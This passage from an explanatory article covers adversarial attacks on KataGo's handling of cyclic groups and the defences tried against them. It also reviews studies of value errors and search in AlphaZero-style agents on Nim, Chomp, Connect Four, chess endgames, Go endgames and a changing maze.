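Search helps the retrained network even more against the last two adversaries than in ordinary play, probably because the network has learned to recognise many doomed rings a few moves before their capture. A search of a few thousand visits can then reach a position that the network evaluates correctly. A search of 512 visits often stops before reaching one, so retraining alone isn't enough either.

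However, the same victim gains only about 100 Elo against the ninth adversary. This adversary received about 5,100 GPU-days of training over the nine rounds, in addition to the original adversary's training. The bamboo-joint adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days in total, by which point it had stopped improving and still won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. How much search helps therefore depends on the attack. The ninth adversary had presumably found rings that the network misjudges for more moves in a row, so even a search of 65,536 visits often ends before it reaches a position that the network values correctly.

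### Are the defences raising the cost of an attack?

There is some evidence that further training makes the blind spots harder to exploit. The May 2024 network lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits, while the 2022 network lost 72% even with about 150 times as much search. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network always used nearly the same inside shape, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because retraining had left fewer rings that work. The final victim of the nine rounds was also much harder to attack at 4,096 visits than the 2022 network was, at least for adversaries that hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds.

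An attacker who already has an older adversary appears to need much less computation. The fine-tuning that beat the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The 9% in the table includes the adversary's earlier training, which an attacker who reuses published weights doesn't have to repeat. These figures are upper limits on the computation an attack requires, since a better training method might need less.

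The defences generalise poorly from one kind of ring to another. In early 2024 the old adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, which would have looked like a nearly complete repair if the team had tested no other adversary. A new adversary showed that KataGo had learned to handle the rings in its training data but had not learned a rule that covers bigger ones. Similarly, the last victim in the nine-round experiment had trained on nine successive versions of the attack and still lost to another version.

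Both readings fit the results. Each round of training removes some of the rings that work as attacks, which makes the next one harder to find, but enough remain that an adversary can still find one.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A Go program fails it if an ordinary skilled player, allowed to take over at well-chosen moments, could consistently turn the program's losses into wins without hindsight. All the defended networks fail this standard, because an amateur who took over in time would almost always capture the group inside the ring or decline to fill the ring's last liberties.

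### Why there are so many kinds of ring

In Go Magic's edited podcast interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because there are too many possible capturing races to cover with examples. Besides the liberties, eyes and kos mentioned earlier, the result of a race can depend on how many liberties the groups share, whether the attacker must play a preparatory move before filling a liberty, and whether a third or fourth group is involved.

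Wu calls this a combinatorial explosion. Suppose that each of two groups can have ten possible numbers of outside liberties and seven possible eye sizes, and that there are six possible numbers of liberties shared between them. That makes 10 × 10 × 7 × 7 × 6 = 29,400 combinations, before counting ko fights, other groups, or the size and shape of the ring. A network can generalise between similar cases, so it doesn't need an example of each combination. But if it generalises wrongly in even one, an adversary that can reliably bring about that combination in play can exploit the error.

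Rings also break rules of thumb that work for other groups. Wu's example is the false eye, which looks like an eye but normally doesn't protect a group, because the opponent can force the owner to fill it in to keep the surrounding stones connected. Players often check the four points diagonally next to an eye, and if the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is usually false. But in a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon, the group loops around through two such eyes. Its stones stay connected the other way round, so the owner never has to fill the eyes and the group lives.

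People also get this wrong at first, but Wu observes that they usually understand it after a few examples, while a network needs many, across many variations. This suggests that training on more positions will keep reducing the number of errors but will not make the network reliable against an opponent who looks for the remaining ones.

### Defences that nobody has tested on KataGo

Tseng and colleagues see some hope because defending against a fixed attack takes relatively little computation. By their figures, the attacks in the nine-round experiment took about 5,100 GPU-days and all nine defences took under 300, a ratio of 18 to 1. If finding attacks took much less computation, a network could train against far more of them. One proposal, latent adversarial training, changes the network's internal activations directly instead of searching for moves that cause an error. This would avoid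 playing most of the games, but it might also train the network against activations that no legal position produces.

Another suggestion is to train against a population of opponents. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) keeps a pool of strategies, trains a new one to beat a mixture of them, adds it to the pool and repeats. An agent trained this way might encounter ring attacks during normal training, because some opponents would benefit from specialising in them. The nine-round experiment was somewhat similar, though each victim trained against only one adversary at a time, and its result casts doubt on whether a small population would be enough.

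DeepMind instead trained DeepNash, its program for the board game Stratego, to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so Go's size alone doesn't rule out the method. But an approximation that is good on average could still have large errors in rare positions, as KataGo already does.

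The last proposal is to keep updating the victim while an adversary learns to beat it. The original cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, so a defender who saw those games would have plenty of warning. The drop from 65% to 3% suggests that retraining on an attack can work well once the defender has seen it. However, this defence works only if the attacker has to practise against the defender's own copy. Anyone can download KataGo, train an adversary in private, and use the finished attack before the defender has seen any of the games.

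### KataGo in late 2026

KataGo's training has continued since these tests, including on positions it misjudges. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, warns that a strong network released in April 2025 may lack some of the latest fixes for blind spots, because training on them was continuing through 2025. It also says that a very small network may be unusually weak in capturing races and with very large groups, "more than neural nets in Go already are".

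KataGo has also begun to use transformers. The release notes for version 1.16.5, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental code for training them, though the program couldn't run them yet. By the summer of 2026, KataGo had released transformer networks for general use. The Go analysis service AI Sensei switched to the strongest one and, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is a vendor's claim about ordinary analysis, and it doesn't mention rings. The earlier transformer agent lost to the cyclic attack, so the new design alone can't be relied on to fix the problem.

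No one appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks on cyclic groups. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that May, because their modified version of the program couldn't run them without further engineering. A useful test would involve training a new adversary against a current network. Reusing the old adversaries would be much less informative, since KataGo has trained on positions from several of them.

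The closest recent result comes from a different program. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ResTNet, the hybrid network mentioned earlier, with a plain convolutional network. Both had ten blocks of layers and learned from a million games by strong human players. On 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. The mean squared error in judging rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. If the values run from −1 to +1, as AlphaZero's do, a network that always output 0 would have an error of 1, so ResTNet still judged rings poorly. This test also used existing games, and a new adversary trained against ResTNet might do better.

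KataGo lost a widely reported match in July 2026, but as far as the press reports show, this weakness was not the cause. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and credits his win in the deciding game to calm, territorial play.

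## What do games with known answers show about value errors and search?

In some games, a computer can work out the true result of every position, so researchers can measure an agent's value errors directly, without an adversary or an expert to find them. Results from these games confirm that search corrects most mistakes when the value head is accurate a few moves later, but in some cases search replaced a correct move with a wrong one.

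### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps. A player may take any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the winner, write each heap's size in binary and add the columns without carrying, so that an odd number of ones gives 1 and an even number gives 0. If every column gives 0, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise that player can win by making the sum zero. For heaps of 3, 5 and 7:

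```
3 = 0 1 1
5 = 1 0 1
7 = 1 1 1
sum 0 0 1
```

In Nim, heaps of 3, 5 and 7 have a nim-sum of 1, so the player to move can win by taking one object from any heap. The other 12 legal moves lose. A single object can therefore reverse the result, since heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are a loss for the player to move.

This makes the value hard for a network to learn. In Go, part of the board usually gives a rough idea of who is ahead, and a network can improve gradually by picking up such hints. Part of a Nim position may give no hint at all. For example, if every heap holds one object, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd, so anyone who can't see one of the heaps knows nothing about the result.

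Nim's arithmetic also applies to other impartial games, where both players have the same moves available. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every finite impartial game in which the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number, and a position is lost for the player to move exactly when this number is zero.

### AlphaZero-style agents on Nim

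In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects. The six-heap board adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board adds heaps of 11 and 13. The network reads the board as a sequence, and networks of this type can in theory represent odd and even counts exactly. The last column of this table follows from the binary rule.

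| Heaps | Possible positions | Passes per move | Value head predicts the right winner | Positions that the player to move wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis interpret the fall from 90% to 50% as a decline to random guessing. But a value head that always predicted a win would score 90% on five heaps, and more on the larger boards if the test positions were a uniform sample. The 90% therefore doesn't prove that the five-heap network had learned the rule. The figures for six and seven heaps are poor by any standard. Separate accuracies for won and lost positions would show much more clearly whether each network had learned the rule.

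The agents' ratings against their own earlier versions rose during training, although the seven-heap agent stopped improving after about 420 rounds. Its policy head still chose winning moves barely more often than a random player did.

The clearest evidence comes from single positions that Zhou and Riis searched with up to 4.2 million passes. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven objects from the heap of nine. The policy head gives 97.4% of its prior to taking eight. The value head correctly rates that move as losing, at −0.99, but search still doesn't find the win. The winning move gets one visit in the first 65,536 passes and about nine in 4.2 million. The selection formula would have given it many more visits if the first had returned a good value, so the value head's estimate for the position after the winning move was probably wrong. The whole game has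 only 3,840 positions, so a program could solve it immediately by listing them all.

Search did find the winning move in a six-heap position (1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10). The policy head gave its highest priors to four losing moves, and the value head wrongly rated one of them at +0.62. The winning move received 0.3% of the visits after 1,024 passes, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after 4.2 million. The priors were less extreme here, with 47% on the top move, so the search tried more of the alternatives.

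At the start of the seven-heap game, the priors are almost uniform and all the values are close to zero. After 4.2 million passes, none of the winning moves stands out. Two of them have 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than an equal share among the 49 legal moves. Zhou and Riis also list taking seven objects from the heap of nine as a winning move, but the winning move from that heap is to take three. The value head doesn't help the search tell winning moves from losing ones, though it isn't confidently wrong, as KataGo's is about cyclic groups.

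Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether odd and even counts were the obstacle. In the first, they replaced the five-heap network with tables that store a separate policy and value for each position. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy head, which suggests the network had trouble generalising. But the value table was no better than the value head, so the experiment doesn't explain the value errors. It also didn't cover the larger boards where those errors were worst.

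In the second experiment, each player could take objects only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one object at a time, and the agent learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the program and its board representation work. But this strategy is so simple that the result does little to explain why ordinary Nim is hard.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, which wins from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two objects and 100 heaps of one. A champion only needs to know to take both objects from the heap of two, because every later move takes a single object and can't change the result. An expert must also handle positions with any number of these heaps left, so it has to determine whether that number is odd.

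### Chomp and Connect Four

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style agents with perfect play in two other games, Chomp and Connect Four. In Chomp, an impartial game on a rectangular grid, a player picks a square and removes it and every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever has to take the top left corner loses. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four of their own.

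An exact solver supplied the best moves in both games. Kong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent:

- a standard AlphaZero agent
- an agent whose network also saw the two previous positions, an idea that Riis had proposed for Nim in 2024 (they tested it only on Chomp)
- an agent that learned partly from the solver

The third agent adds a term to the usual training loss:

loss = policy loss + value loss − λ · Σ q(a) · log p(a)

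Here p(a) is the network's prior for a move, and q splits nearly all its probability equally among the moves the solver ranks best. λ is the weight on this term. The search and the value head's training targets stay the same.

The full-game figures below come from 60 self-play games per agent across three training runs. There are only 34 to 56 random positions per game.

| Game | Agent | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions | Games without a mistake |
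|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 50.0% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Previous positions | 48.3% | 17.6% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Solver's moves | 94.8% | 100% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 40.0% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Previous positions | 46.3% | 28.6% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Solver's moves | 100% | 82.9% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 58.9% | 0 of 60 |
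| Connect Four | Solver's moves | 84.9% | 76.8% | 0 of 60 |

On the 10 by 11 board, the agent that learned from the solver played perfectly from the starting position but missed the best move in six of 35 random positions. These errors would matter in a match only if an opponent could steer the game into such positions.

The standard agent also played perfectly in the published games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards. It first took the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which left two arms of equal length, and then copied each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. This strategy always wins on a square board and doesn't require calculating Grundy numbers. It isn't available on rectangular boards, where the standard agent usually chose a wrong first move.

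Kong and colleagues also measured how often self-play gives a position the wrong result. In the standard agent's Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions (14%) that were lost against best play. In Chomp, the rate was 3% on the smaller rectangular board and 4% on the larger. Learning from the solver didn't always reduce the rate, which rose to 14% on the 9 by 10 board.

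These results are limited evidence about AlphaZero because the agents trained for only 7,000 games of Chomp or 14,000 of Connect Four. More training might have closed much of the gap. In Connect Four, the solver also ranks fast wins above slow ones, so some moves counted as mistakes may still have won. Go also has no exact solver to learn from.

Value networks can also make very confident wrong predictions in small games. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* compared AlphaZero's values with the true results and found a cluster of errors above 3.5. If these are squared errors, the maximum is 4, so the value head predicted an almost certain win for the wrong player. Such a cluster doesn't fit the assumption that value errors follow a bell curve around zero.

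### Chess endgames

Chess is unsolved, but endgame tablebases list the result and the best moves for every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. They ran it on all non-trivial positions with three or four pieces and counted a mistake when its move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

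The rates below combine their counts for six four-piece endgames, about 20.6 million positions in total. The strong network was the best of its series up to May 2021, and the weak one came from early in the same series.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Search removed about 92% of the weak network's mistakes and 98.5% of the strong one's, so it helped proportionally more when the network was already good. The strong network without search still made fewer mistakes than the weak one with 400 passes.

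Without search, the strong network was least accurate on rare kinds of position. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate, the smaller groups generally had higher error rates. In the endgame of queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the network made mistakes in 2% of the draws and 0.15% of the wins. This fits the argument that training covers rare positions poorly, although a count of tablebase positions is only a rough guide to what appeared in self-play. With 400 passes, the remaining mistakes in this endgame were all in positions far from checkmate.

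Haque and colleagues examined four positions in detail. The table compares a winning move with a move that only draws.

| | Winning move: prior, value | Drawing move: prior, value | What search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.097, 0.348 | 0.107, 0.007 | Corrects the network after a few passes |
| B | 0.284, 0.850 | 0.323, 0.914 | Chooses a winning move only after about 12,000 passes |
| C | 0.073, 0.271 | 0.070, 0.283 | Replaces the right move with the wrong one, then corrects itself |
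| D | 0.356, 0.105 | 0.348, 0.146 | Replaces the right move and corrects itself only after about 2,700 passes |

In positions C and D, the policy head alone would have played the winning move. Search made the choice worse because the value head slightly preferred the position after the drawing move. Search recovered once it reached later positions that the value head judged more accurately. In D, the winning move's average value jumped after about 2,200 passes, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, concludes that, in general, search does worse than no search if the value head is consistently far off throughout the positions below a move.

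Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to five pieces and to Stockfish, a chess program that combines minimax-style search with a small, fast network. They set both programs to an Elo of 2,850. Without search, Leela made a mistake in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Leela again did badly in drawn positions with queen against rook, making mistakes in 4.6% of them. Sadmine and colleagues also tested a search of up to 400 positions on four sets, and both programs made far fewer mistakes with it.

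In positions with more pieces, even a very long search by Leela can miss a forced win. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game against Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela gave the first move a prior of 16.5%, but didn't find the checkmate after searching more than a million positions. According to *Chess AI* (2021), Leela also missed the checkmate in a chess puzzle after searching 60 million positions. It spent 92.5% of the search on a different first move and 7.4%, or over four million positions, on the right one. The solution is a search trap in reverse. It involves a sacrifice when the player is already behind in material, so the winning line looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

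### Go endgames

Husna and Müller (2025) ran a similar test on Go endgames in *Analysing KataGo*. In their puzzles, safe stones divide the board into separate small areas, so a solver can analyse each one and find the best move overall. White is to move and can win by half a point. As in Nim, the winner depends on exactly how the independent parts combine.

A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of the 22 original puzzles without search, and in 74% with 100 visits. As Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400, the success rate rose at first and then fell.

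In one puzzle, KataGo switched to a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but a longer search went back to a losing one. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so it couldn't distinguish them from the winning ones. In another puzzle, KataGo's estimate for the only winning move rose and then fell, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to a losing move.

These puzzles are a small example of a real program playing worse with deeper search, a possibility that Nguyen and Ramanujan had left open. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because there are only 22 puzzles and the differences between moves are small. Husna and Müller suggest that even with 102,400 visits, KataGo picks the correct move in such positions partly by luck.

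KataGo also played matches against the solver from easier endgames that it should have won. With 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of the games from one set and in all the games from another. Husna and Müller found that most of its difficulties were in long corridors of territory, where several moves have similar values. The network often ranks a simple capture above the best move, even though the capture is worth slightly less.

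In Go, one distant stone in a ladder's path can reverse the result, much as one object can in Nim, but KataGo's input features already mark ladders.

### Finding contradictions without the answer

Most chess positions are in no tablebase, but a program's evaluations can still contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela for such contradictions, by default with 400 passes of search per position. It used four kinds of test:

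- If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change that player's expected result.
- Playing the move that the program itself recommends shouldn't change the expected result either.
- Swapping the two sides and mirroring the board shouldn't change the value for the player to move.
- If there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the value. (Pawns would break the symmetry because they move in only one direction.)

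The first three tests used 400,000 positions from real games. The fourth used 200,000 artificial positions, each in seven rotated or reflected versions, and recorded the largest difference in value.

When two value estimates contradict each other, the gap between them gives a minimum size for the error, even if nobody knows the true value. Suppose the program rates a position at +0.9 for White, then rates the position after White's only legal move at −0.1 for White. Both positions have the same true value, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong by 0.5 or more.

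Two estimates can agree and both be wrong. A Go network that misjudges a cyclic group will probably also misjudge it in a rotated copy of the position. Playing KataGo's recommended move and searching again would also not reveal the error until the estimate drops sharply.

### A maze that changes after training

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested what happens when a network's training is out of date but the simulator is correct. Their agent learned to cross an 8 by 8 maze with two walls, each with one gap. They then moved one or both gaps and left the network unchanged. The search evidently used the new layout, because its planned paths ran into the new obstacles.

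Standard AlphaZero did worst when the two gaps swapped sides, which reversed the route it had learned. It hardly improved even with a relatively large search budget. Ignoring the policy network's priors helped in some of the other mazes, but the agent still did much worse than Tamassia and Böhmer's method.

The old value network still gives high values to positions in front of a gap that is now closed. If the agent walks into the wall, it stays where it is and receives no penalty, so the search can repeat this move and keep getting the same high value. The only correction is the discount factor of 0.95, which would still leave a wrong value at almost half its original size after 14 such moves.

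Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search:

1. They removed the exploration term from the selection formula, so the search follows the best average and builds a deeper tree.
2. They kept the relevant part of the tree after each real move instead of starting again.
3. They stopped the search from returning to a position that it had already visited on the same path.

With all three changes, the agent found near-optimal routes in every test maze, even with a small search budget. The third change mattered most. Without it, the agent almost never reached the goal when the gaps had swapped sides, whatever its budget. In one test, a 512-position search without this change kept returning to the closed corner, while a search with it found a way round and reached the goal several times.

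In the maze, removing exploration helps the agent deal with a wrong value because the search can go deep enough to discover that the old route is blocked. Removing exploration would be riskier in a game with an opponent, where the search also has to find replies that look bad at first. The ban on repeated positions wouldn't help KataGo much, because superko already prevents most repetition in Go.
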